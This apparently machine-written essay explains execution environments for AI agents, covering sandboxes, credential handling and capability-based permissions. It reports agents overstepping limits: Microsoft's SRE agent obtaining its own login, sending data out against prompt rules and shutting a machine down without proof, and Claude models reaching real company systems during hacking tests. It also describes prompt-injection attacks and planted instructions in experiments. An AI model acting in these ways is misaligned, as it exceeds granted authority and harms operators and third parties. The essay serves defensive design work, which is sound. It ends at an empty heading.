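# Execution environments for AI agents, described by capability, identity and evidence, and where their credentials are held

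## How an agent runs, and what goes wrong in one shared environment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and using each result to choose the next action. An execution environment is the computer, or isolated part of one, where those actions happen. It has its own files, its own network access, and an identity that other systems recognize. Early agents had a single environment, but newer ones may have several, such as one for writing code, one for reviewing it, one for running tests, and a web browser already logged in to somebody's accounts. How much harm an agent can do, and how well anyone can reconstruct its work afterwards, depends a good deal on how its builders set up these environments and where they keep the passwords and keys the work requires.

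### One tool call, from request to result

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so a second program, the harness, calls the model in a loop and acts on its output. The agent's tools are the operations the harness offers, such as running a command, editing a file, searching the web or restarting a server.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness first assembles a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the files and network access open to shell commands, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies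 with either a closing message to the user or a tool call.

In this example, the model's reply is a call to the shell tool, which runs commands on the computer. The call has a few text fields: the tool's name, a command that prints the README, the folder to run it in and an identifier. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads these fields and starts a process to run the command. The harness captures the output, adds the call and the output to the end of the prompt with the same identifier, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model's next reply can then draw on the file's contents, and a later call might write the diagram into the file. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, which can be after hundreds of calls.

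A model can fail to follow the permissions described in that prompt. Reliably stopping a forbidden command requires a sandbox, an execution environment isolated from the machine and systems around it. A sandbox covers only the tools that run inside it. Codex, for example, applies its sandbox only to its shell tool. Bolin notes that tools a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore have tools that run outside it.

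The remaining part is the log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, describes a hosted agent service made up of a harness, a sandbox and a log called the session. The session records everything that happened and is append-only, meaning new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the session and continues from the last event.

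The control plane is all the parts that create environments, set policy on what each may do, and route tool calls. The harness is one of these parts. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines the term with a similar scope, from policy enforcement and request routing to memory management and log collection. A United Nations University report on agent harnesses separates the harness from the environment in much the same way. It describes the environment as the files, browsers, shells and databases in which the agent acts, and says the harness organises how model output turns into tool calls and observations.

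### Keys, and the text an agent reads

Most useful work involves other systems, and an agent usually needs a credential to use them. A credential is a key, token, password or cookie that makes another system accept a request. Many are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard for one widespread type, the bearer token. It defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token therefore does not show whether a request came from the agent, a script the agent downloaded, or a stranger who found the token in a log. One defence is to make tokens expire quickly. The sample token in the standard expires after an hour, but it comes with a refresh token, a second credential used to obtain new tokens,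 and anyone who copies the refresh token may have access for much longer.

A stolen key or document must leave the environment before anyone elsewhere can use it. Network traffic leaving an environment is called egress, and operators often limit it to a list of approved addresses.

The other worry is incoming text, because the prompt grows with every tool result and the results contain things other people wrote. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers it towards someone else's aims. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. A similar attack worked on databases for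 years, until engineers found a way to make the database treat a user's input strictly as data. David C doubts that models will get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it and has no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document. Training and careful marking of untrusted text make an attack less likely to succeed, but some risk remains and the designer of an agent has to plan for it.

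How well a sandbox contains code depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which programs reach files, memory and the network. Code in a Linux container calls the host machine's kernel directly, which every container on that machine shares, and kernel features restrict what the code can see and request. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let the code escape. Operators can block more kernel calls, but this breaks ordinary software. The *Firecracker* paper (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 kernel calls that a typical Ubuntu installation needs to run without problems. A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware, and the processor helps isolate that kernel from the host's. Virtual machines typically took seconds to start, which made them awkward for small jobs. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote to run its cloud customers'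 code, leaves out most of the simulated hardware. The resulting microVM starts running the customer's program in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory.

A separate kernel does nothing, however, about a valid key lying inside the sandbox next to an open network connection.

### Everything on one machine

The first coding assistants had hardly any separation between the harness, model-written code, tools and credentials, which all shared the programmer's computer. Thariq Shihipar explains why in Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, published in September 2025. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, needed the tools that programmers use every day to find and edit files and to run and debug code, and it got them through access to the user's terminal. Boris Cherny, its lead engineer, said in Latent Space's podcast episode *Claude Code*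 that the code would ideally always run in a container, but that doing this for everything was a lot of work and most people would not bother.

The layout was tolerable because the person at the keyboard could look at a command before it ran. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a coding agent runs commands with the user's own permissions, and that users who have to approve action after action may start approving without reading. Cat Wu, the product manager for Claude Code, said in the Latent Space interview that the team had added automatic acceptance because many users wanted the assistant to edit files and run tests alone and then come back to them.

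Companies then used the same layout on servers, where there may be nobody watching. The first version of Anthropic's hosted service put the session, harness and sandbox in one container. This let the agent edit files directly and meant engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. Earlier models also could not cope with spreading their work over several environments. But when a container failed, the session was lost. An engineer looking at a stuck session could not tell a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a dead container without opening a shell in an environment that often held the user's data. Model-written code also ran beside the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic has since moved the harness out of the container, though its *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the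 shared container as a common choice among builders of agents.

Model-written code can use the host's files, network and identity. It can also read, and perhaps change, the harness's own program and settings, so any check inside the harness is only as trustworthy as those files. According to NVIDIA, the harness can inspect a command before it starts, but even if nothing has tampered with the harness, it cannot see or control what any program launched by that command does.

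### Four failures without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It reads alerts, logs and source code to look for the cause of a fault, and can act on the live systems that customers depend on. Microsoft (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agent covered more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents. Its first design followed that of the coding assistants and kept everything on one machine. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, published in August 2026 by Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, who work on the product, describes four failures that led Microsoft to change the design.

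In one case, during an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a service that hosts code, expired. The agent obtained a new login for itself, with a researcher completing the sign-in, and kept the resulting tokens in its own files. The harness should have been the only source of credentials. This raises the questions of where credentials are held and what can issue new ones.

In another case, the agent had to interpret a screenshot from an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It was a test image, but it could just as easily have contained a customer's data. Although the prompt forbade the transfer, the network allowed it, so the problem is what the environment can reach.

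In the third failure, the agent appeared almost conscientious. It found a credential that someone had left in a customer's code repository, quoted it in its findings, and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. Security teams replace exposed keys from time to time and have lists of the places to update, but those lists don't include investigation summaries or an agent's memory. The case raises the question of what goes into records and who can read them later.

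In another case, an agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because the situation matched an earlier one in its memory where shutting down had been safe. The agent was authorized to shut machines down, but it had no proof that this one was safe to lose. The case raises the question of what should happen when such proof is missing.

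None of these four cases involved an attack, so a defence that detects malicious text would have found nothing to detect. An attacker could have made matters worse, because outsiders can write to many of the channels that an agent reads. Mehta and Agarwal observe that a command runs the same way whether it came from a model's error or an injection. Microsoft gives no failure rates for its year in production, so the cases are good evidence that such failures happen to careful builders, but they don't show how often.

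A better model may not prevent all of these failures. A more reliable one might well have stopped at the failed safety check. The login and the screenshot are harder to explain as lapses, because in both cases the agent found a resourceful way round an obstacle. Its makers wanted that resourcefulness in other situations, and a more skilful model could find more ways round obstacles. Mehta and Agarwal expect better models to make mistakes less often, but not to reduce the damage a given mistake can do.

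The shared machine explains only some of these failures. It explains the login, because the agent could read the harness's files, and the screenshot, because model-written code could use the host's network. Microsoft has closed both routes by running that code in a microVM separate from the harness and blocking outbound traffic unless a rule permits it. A microVM would not have kept the customer's secret from the agent, because the secret was ordinary text in a repository that the agent had good reason to read. The shutdown used valid access for a permitted kind of action, and isolation does not prevent unwise use of permitted access.

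A description that covers only how well an environment is isolated will therefore miss half of these failures. Mehta and Agarwal ask of a shared agent who is making the request, what authority that person has, what the environment can reach and where the credentials are held while it runs. They later add what evidence supported each consequential action. For a single environment, whether it is used for coding, review, verification or browsing, these reduce to four questions: what it can do, for whom it acts, what evidence supports its actions and where its credentials are held.

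## What an environment can do, and for how long

Microsoft's agent sent a screenshot to a public website without a tool for that purpose. A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do. Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when many users' programs began to run on one machine. One answer was to give each running program an explicit list of rights, each called a capability.

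### Capabilities, access lists, roles and tools

A capability is a specific, transferable right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading one file or sending to one mailbox. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), a survey of capability-based machines, describes a data structure that contains an identifier for one object and the operations the holder may perform on it. The earliest capability design in Levy's table of systems is a 1966 plan from MIT. In that plan, every computation had its own list of capabilities, could use nothing outside the list, and gained and lost entries as it ran.

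Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves, by itself, that whoever presents it may access the object it names. To prevent forgery, normally only the operating system or the hardware can change a program's list of capabilities. The program refers to an entry by its position, for instance by asking to write to the file in entry 4. The number 4 is a handle, useless outside the component that looks it up. A bearer token, by contrast, is a string that any program can copy, and one token often covers a whole account.

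Levy compares capabilities with access control lists, the more familiar arrangement, using a table that has a row for each user, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. The column for a mailbox is its access control list: Fred and Molly may send, and Sandy may send and receive. Fred's row is his capability list, which includes permission to read and write one file, read another, and send to the mailbox. With access control lists, a program can name any object, and the system then checks whether the user running the program is on that object's list. With capabilities, a program can name only objects for which it holds a capability, so naming an object also proves the right to use it.

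A role, such as "developer" or "on-call engineer", is a label for a kind of user to which other systems attach rights. It identifies who is acting and usually carries much broader rights than one task requires. A tool menu, the list of tools and arguments in the model's prompt, influences what the model will try, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Agent libOS* that a tool's description is not proof of any right to use it. AI companies also use "capability" in a separate sense, to mean a model's skill. A model may know how to delete a database without having a connection to one.

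An agent's authority, meaning everything it can bring about directly or indirectly, can be much wider than its list of capabilities. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit one test file and run its tests can run anything the sandbox permits, because a test file contains ordinary code.

A capability is hard to take back because its holder can pass it on. If Ann gives Bob a capability for a file, he may store copies in places she doesn't know about. In a remedy designers found in the 1970s, Ann instead gives Bob a capability for an intermediate object that points to the file. She can then end his access by destroying that object, which makes all his copies useless at once.

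### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells how an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, convinced him that capabilities were necessary. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it update STAT, the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

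The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but the code was older than the directory's name, and some people had a legitimate right to put files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permission and the customer's, but some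 applications soon needed more than two, and the system also had permissions for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

In Hardy's account, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one to use for a particular write. Under a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one, so nobody would need to check file names.

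Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Write Priv(X) for the set of pairs (o, r) such that X has the right to operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a pair (o, r) for which:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the right;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

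At Tymshare, U was the customer, D the compiler, and (o, r) the pair (write, BILL). But the harmless write to STAT also seems to satisfy the definition, because the customer had no right to write to STAT, the compiler did, and the customer's request to compile a program caused the write. Gallo's model can avoid this result because it allows Priv to include operations that a user is entitled to cause, as well as those the user may perform directly. Tymshare's customers were entitled to cause an entry in the statistics, but not a change to the bills. Somebody still has to decide what each user may cause, because the model doesn't specify it.

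An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's credentials is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* for coding agents, whose authority comes from the person who installed them but whose instructions may come from the last file or tool description they read. Hardy's solution partly applies to agents. A web page can contain a file name or an instruction but cannot supply a capability, so if an agent used only the capabilities supplied with a request, the page could not make it do anything the request did not already allow.

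Agents tend to hold many rights at once and choose among them. Gallo proves that if a program may use any right it holds, whichever request it is serving, the confused deputy problem can recur even when each right is a capability. Gallo's remedy requires that the rights at each step be a subset of those at the step before (Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ), and that each step come with proof that it continues the same request. An agent working for two customers could then use only the rights that came with the current customer's request. The paper specifies this defence but does not test it, and leaves the construction of the proof to a companion design. Injected text could still lead an agent to misuse rights that belong to the current request, which is a reason to keep those rights few and short-lived.

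### Available, reachable, admissible and executable

Coding agents often receive broad access for a whole task, even when they need a particular file for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to describe a temporary capability that remains usable after the reason for it has gone. The paper presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and decides whether to allow each call.

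PORTICO separates four senses in which an agent "can" do something. An operation is available if the harness has a tool for it. It is reachable if the sandbox also lets that tool get to the resource. It is admissible if the policy for the task allows it now or could allow it after a later grant. And it is executable now only if a valid capability for it exists at this moment. Each set lies inside the one before:

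available ⊇ reachable ⊇ admissible ⊇ executable now

Microsoft's agent was able to send its screenshot out, although the rules in its prompt prohibited the transfer. A sandbox determines only what an agent can reach. For an agent in the middle of a task, the useful distinctions are often among the files within reach, between one it should never open, one it may need later, and one it needs now.

PORTICO describes each requested operation with six values, written β = (u, p, r, e, ι, φ). The paper's running example is a task to add an optional timeout, the time a program waits before giving up. The agent has to carry the setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. When it reads the second file, the six values are as follows.

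| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | tool | `read_file` |
| p | privilege the tool needs | read |
| r | resource | `src/serialization.py` |
| e | kind of effect | inspecting code |
| ι | purpose within the task | propagating the timeout |
| φ | phase of the work | patching |

The resource alone would not be enough to decide whether to allow an action, because reading a file and overwriting it carry different risks, and a read that makes sense during inspection may have no purpose later. A model could claim any purpose that might win approval, so PORTICO takes the phase from its own records and checks the claimed purpose against the tool, the written policy and the state of the task.

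The six values identify an operation but do not give the right to perform it. A capability in PORTICO combines these values with a record of where the right came from, which is either the task's initial set or a grant with its own identifier, period of validity and handle. PORTICO permits a call if it breaks no general ban, fits the current phase, and uses a capability from the initial set or from a grant that is still open.

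All of this comes from a contract, a file someone writes before the task starts. It lists what the agent has from the beginning, what it may ask for, which events end each grant, and what stays forbidden throughout.

### One grant, from request to refusal

In the timeout example, the agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file, and the command that runs those tests. It first tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. The request sounds plausible, but the contract forbids it, so PORTICO denies it and leaves the agent's capabilities unchanged.

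The agent next asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. A rule in the contract covers reading and writing that file, and reading its tests, while the agent is inspecting, patching or testing. PORTICO issues the grant, which creates handles with names such as `g0001:r1`, and offers them to the model on its next turn. The model must then use the read handle to read the file and the write handle to edit it.

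PORTICO closes the grant when the tests pass, or when the phase or subgoal ends. It does not close the grant just because the model says it has finished, since it accepts such reports only from trusted sources, such as a test process it launched itself. Once the grant closes, its handles disappear from the model's options. If the model repeats an old handle anyway, PORTICO finds that the grant has closed and refuses the call before the tool runs. This is Ann's intermediate object again, since the model has only a name and PORTICO has removed what the name pointed to. To edit the file again, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a new trusted event such as a person's approval or the start of another phase.

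Closing a grant can prevent later reads and writes, but it cannot protect a secret the model has already read, because that text stays in the prompt. If a call is already under way when a grant closes, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, or the call may go through. The guarantees cover only calls that pass through PORTICO. In this example the agent can both edit and run a test file, and the test's code can access whatever the sandbox allows. Santos-Grueiro assumes a separate sandbox for running such code and leaves attacks that bypass the monitor out of scope.

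### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model, in small artificial repositories. They included 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources within reach; 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a file beyond the initial set; and 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading text. Each scenario and task ran five times under each of five arrangements: full access; a fixed allowlist of tools and paths that was the same for every task; a sandbox that confined the agent to its workspace and limited its network access and processes; PORTICO with grants; and PORTICO with only the initial set of capabilities.

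| | Full access | Allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO | PORTICO without grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, scenarios with tempting resources | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Success rate, boundary tasks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Share of runs within scope, boundary tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Violation rate, tasks with hostile text | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

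As Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, the same contract determined both what PORTICO refused and what the scorer counted as a violation. A monitor that works as designed will therefore score zero whether or not the contract is sensible, which makes PORTICO's zeros less impressive. The figures for the other arrangements are more informative, because they show that this model went after forbidden resources whenever it had full access, and that an ordinary allowlist or sandbox stopped it in fewer than one run in five. However, the scenarios were built around temptations, so the rate of 1.00 is not an estimate for everyday work.

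The choice of model probably also matters. In a small additional test with full access, GPT-5.5 went outside its scope in two of three tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed within it in all three.

The success rates support granting capabilities on request. With only its initial capabilities, the agent finished 21 percent of runs on the boundary tasks, which would lead most operators to give wide access from the start. When it could ask for more, it finished 87 percent and still never left the contract's scope.

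To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same turns but never closed them. Both finished the work in all ten runs and stayed in scope. The agent then tried to reread a resource after the reason for access had ended. PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the other version allowed it every time. Santos-Grueiro scored this part using separate files that the monitor never read, which removes the circularity in the main results. The outcome still follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never cancels a handle will keep accepting it.

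A further test examined whether a model would use leftover access. In each of six cases, the model received a live handle, used it once for a legitimate purpose, and then encountered a planted instruction to use it again after the grant should have ended. The cases covered file writes, changes to version control, and network traffic to dummy addresses. The forbidden action went through in all six cases without closure and in none with PORTICO. Prompt injection can therefore exploit leftover access, but six purpose-built cases don't show how often attackers would find it.

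Another comparison tested PORTICO's short tool menu against a much broader one, with the same checks applied when the model tried to use an option. Over 20 runs, the monitor blocked 84 attempts with the broad menu and 67 with the short one. In eight other tasks the order was reversed, with 39 blocked attempts under the broad menu and 48 under the short one. No forbidden action succeeded with either menu. The check on the handle provided the protection, and the evidence that a shorter menu adds to it is weak.

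Agents finish less work when grants are closed. PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs on the boundary tasks, compared with 180 for the allowlist and the sandbox. Some runs failed because a grant was too narrow or the contract had no rule the agent could invoke, and others failed because the model behaved erratically.

Santos-Grueiro also tried 14 tasks on fixed copies of real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. All the arrangements completed every task without a violation, so PORTICO did no harm and had no measurable benefit in this test. In supplementary runs that paired such tasks with several models, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations, while the version that never closed grants succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to grants that ended too early, contracts with no trusted way to reopen access, and models that did not request it again.

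Losing about a quarter of the work is a large loss. It may be acceptable for access to a production server or an outside network, where one late action can do lasting damage, but it is harder to justify for rereading a source file. The paper does not measure how long people take to write and review contracts, but it does show that mistakes in them matter. In one check, a contract that wrongly allowed access to the packaging notes produced the expected violation.

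### Capabilities in the programming language

PORTICO refuses late requests when they arrive, whereas *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch the problem before the agent's code runs. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each one first. A capability here is an ordinary value in the program, such as an object that gives access to one folder. Each value's type records which capabilities the value could use, and the compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type does not declare.

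A grant in this system lasts for one block of code. The program asks for a folder, receives an object that represents it, and loses the object when the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by having the block return a function that reads a file in the folder later. The function's type would have to mention the folder object, which has no meaning outside the block, so the program does not compile.

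The same method can protect secrets, whereas closing a grant cannot protect them once the model has read them. The system puts a sensitive document in a wrapper. The agent's program can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, and so cannot write a file or send a request, and the result stays in the wrapper. In the paper's example, an agent has to summarise the changes between confidential contracts. The main model writes a program without seeing the contracts. The program fetches them, computes the differences, passes those to a separate model that has no tools, and writes the summary to a file. A wrapper could have kept the customer's credential out of the notes of Microsoft's agent, but only if somebody had marked the file as sensitive beforehand, and people who leave credentials in a repository usually haven't noticed them.

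The scheme assumes that the agent's main model may be entirely hostile. It relies on the compiler, the library of capabilities, the program that runs the checked code and, where one is used, a local model for confidential material. It also forbids some features of Scala, such as unchecked type conversions, that would prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. In the team's experiments, agents could write code under these rules with no significant loss in task performance. The protection covers only what passes through the compiler, so an agent that also has an ordinary shell can do whatever that shell allows.

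### Capabilities in the runtime

Zhang's *Agent libOS* is meant for long-running agents that acquire new tools, including some they write themselves. Its main rule is that a new tool widens what an agent can request but gives it no new rights over existing resources. An action goes ahead only if the agent's process is live, the process holds a matching capability, the task's overall limit allows the action, a policy or a person approves it, it fits within the budget, and it goes through a known, typed operation. A person's approval therefore cannot make up for a missing capability.

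If an operator restores a long-running agent from a saved copy, rights withdrawn since the copy was made could come back with it. PORTICO's short tasks don't have this problem. Zhang's system prevents it by restoring only the rights that are still valid at the time. In the main evaluation, the system completed all 33 tasks and recorded no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. Zhang doesn't claim that these results would hold beyond the configurations tested.

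Hegelich and colleagues' system stores capabilities in tokens protected by a cryptographic code. An agent that delegates work can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, but cannot remove any. The tokens are one part of a larger set of fixed checks. Before the team adjusted them in light of the test, these checks blocked 93.9 percent of the prepared attacks and refused none of the harmless requests. A language model acting as judge blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 percent of the harmless requests. The judge had only four billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger model would perform.

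Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities on top of traditional access rules ended up with the drawbacks of both. This applies to all these designs because they sit on top of ordinary operating systems, which mostly grant access based on which user a program runs as. A program that gets around the added layer has that user's full permissions.

### When the description is false

A contract or a sandbox setting is useful only if the people who rely on it know what the environment can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet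 access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, identified by the technology news site The Decoder as Irregular. By September Anthropic had counted four such incidents, all in tests from the same firm.

In PORTICO's terms, the reachable set was far larger than the prompt's author believed. The sentence about internet access described the network settings but had no effect on them. The same is true of the description of network access in Codex's prompt.

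A false description of an environment may be worse than none, because a model told it is in a closed simulation has some reason to treat every machine it finds as part of the exercise, including a real company's server. This only partly excuses the models, since Anthropic's September assessment found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Finding out afterwards what the environments had reached took a lot of work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs. For the later assessment, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. Checking beforehand would take much less work. A script inside the environment tries to contact an outside address, and the test does not start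 if the script succeeds. This check covers only the routes its author thought of, so it works best where the network blocks all outbound traffic by default and the operator opens specific addresses as needed.

A connectivity check would not have helped in another case from the same summer. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Internet access lets an agent contact any machine that will respond, so a narrower list of addresses might have limited the damage. But such a list only determines which machines an agent can contact. Whether the agent may log in to one of them and change something depends on whose permission it has.

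## Whose authority an environment carries

An environment's identity is the principal (a person, organisation or program that can hold rights) under which it acts. Other systems record this identity and rely largely on it when they accept or refuse an agent's request. When Microsoft's agent had a researcher complete a new GitHub sign-in, the agent probably changed its identity as well as its credential, because that kind of sign-in normally gives a program access to the account of whoever completes it.

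### The person, the agent, the environment and the credential

Suppose Maya, who works in accounts, asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The agent is the model and its harness, the environment is the laptop or microVM where the agent's tools run, and the credential is the token that the mail service accepts.

An agent, the person it works for, the environment it runs in and the credentials it uses can vary separately, though people often treat them as one thing. Two copies of the same agent may work for two people at once, and one environment may run both an agent and a script the agent has just downloaded. A token can also remain valid after the task ends, the environment is shut down and the person it was issued for leaves the company.

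No common type of credential identifies the user, the program and the task together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the main types. A fixed key proves only that the caller has the key. A user's sign-in identifies the person but does not show that she wanted a particular action. An identity issued to a running program identifies the program, but the receiving service still has to find out whom the program is working for and on what task.

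Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, objects that OAuth identifies the registered application to a service but not which agent inside it made a decision. Sharif proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, separate from that of the person it serves. An investigator could then tell two copies apart, but still couldn't tell whether a given action came from Maya's request or from text in one of her emails, because the agent would sign the action with the same identity either way.

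### Borrowed login, own account or delegation

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses Maya's login. It can then do whatever she can do, and the log records its actions as hers. In *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe this as common, both where people give agents their passwords and where an agent runs on a laptop under the user's account. This arrangement needs no change to the services involved. But if the agent pays the wrong supplier, neither Maya nor her employer can show whether she or the agent made the payment.

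The agent can also have its own account. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service works this way, according to Surapani and colleagues. Each agent runs under a role with set permissions, and Amazon's records link every call to that role but don't include the person who made the request. This suits a nightly job that nobody in particular requested. If a whole team uses the agent, its account needs enough rights for the most demanding task. A junior employee may then be able to use those rights just by asking, which is the confused deputy problem again.

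Under delegation, the agent acts as itself on behalf of a named user. A service can then check the rights of both and record both names.

| | Borrowed login | Own account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights that apply | Maya's | The agent's | Those that both have, if the service checks both |
| Entry in the log | Maya | The agent | The agent, for Maya |
| Main weakness | Nobody can tell the agent from Maya | Anyone who can instruct the agent can use its rights | Every service has to support it |

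### How an environment proves its identity

Delegation requires the agent to have its own identity, but a program that has just started has no obvious way to prove its identity. Giving it a password does not solve this, because something then has to deliver and protect the password. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* sets out a standard for workload identity (the identity of a running program) that avoids this problem.

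1. An operator chooses a name for the program. The name has two parts, a trust domain, such as a company's test systems, and a path within it, such as `payments/web-fe` for the web pages of a payments service.
2. When the program starts, it asks a local interface for its identity and presents no secret. The software behind the interface can check which program is asking from facts that the operating system supplies about the process.
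3. The program receives a document that contains its name and carries the signature of the trust domain's authority. The document is valid for a limited time. It may also contain a public key, in which case the program keeps the matching private key.
4. The program presents the document to another service. The service checks the signature and, where there is a key, has the program prove that it holds the private half.

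The proof in the last step makes a stolen copy of the document useless without the private key. The standard also allows a token form, which an attacker can copy in transit and reuse, so SPIFFE recommends using the certificate form wherever possible.

An environment's identity may cover more than a single agent. SPIFFE lets an administrator allow any process on a certain set of machines to present a given identity. In an agent's sandbox, that would include a downloaded script. An operator who wants other systems to distinguish the harness from the code it runs has to put them in separate environments with separate identities.

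The document is also a poor place for Maya's name or role. SPIFFE warns that roles and group memberships can change before a document expires. It also warns that a service should be wary of another organisation's assurance that it has authenticated a customer. An intruder who controlled that organisation's signing authority could name any customer.

### How one token names a user and an agent

The user's name can instead come from a token exchange. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how to trade one token for another at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. In its delegation example, an administrator acts for a user.

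1. The program making the request sends the server two tokens. The subject token represents the user, and the actor token represents the administrator. The request also names the service where the program will use the new token, and it can ask for a particular scope, which is a list of permitted kinds of access.
2. The server validates both tokens. The user's token has a field called `may_act` that names the administrator, and the server can use it to decide whether this administrator may act for this user.
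3. The server issues a token in which the field `sub` (subject) names the user and `act` (actor) names the administrator.
4. The program presents the new token, and the receiving service applies its rules to the user and the current actor.

In Maya's task, Maya would be the subject and the agent would be the actor. The agent could use its workload identity to obtain the actor token.

The actor token is optional. If the program sends only the subject token, the new token names only Maya, and the receiving service cannot distinguish the program from her. The standard calls this impersonation. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs in which every action appears to be Maya's. The new token is safer than her password, though, because the server can limit its scope and lifetime.

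When an agent passes work on, the server can place one `act` field inside another, so the token lists the earlier actors as well as the current one. But Jones and colleagues forbid services to use the earlier actors in access decisions. A payments service may record that a request came through an agent that reads email, but it may not refuse the request for that reason. Any limit on the task must go elsewhere in the token, such as in its scope.

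The standard suggests giving the new token a limited scope and a short lifetime to protect against abuse, but it does not require the scope to shrink. In the delegation example, the new token has the same scope as the user's token and expires 59 minutes after it. The exchange does not cancel the original tokens, and cancelling the user's token later does not necessarily cancel the new one. Whoever runs the authorization server has to add these restrictions.

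### Which rights are left

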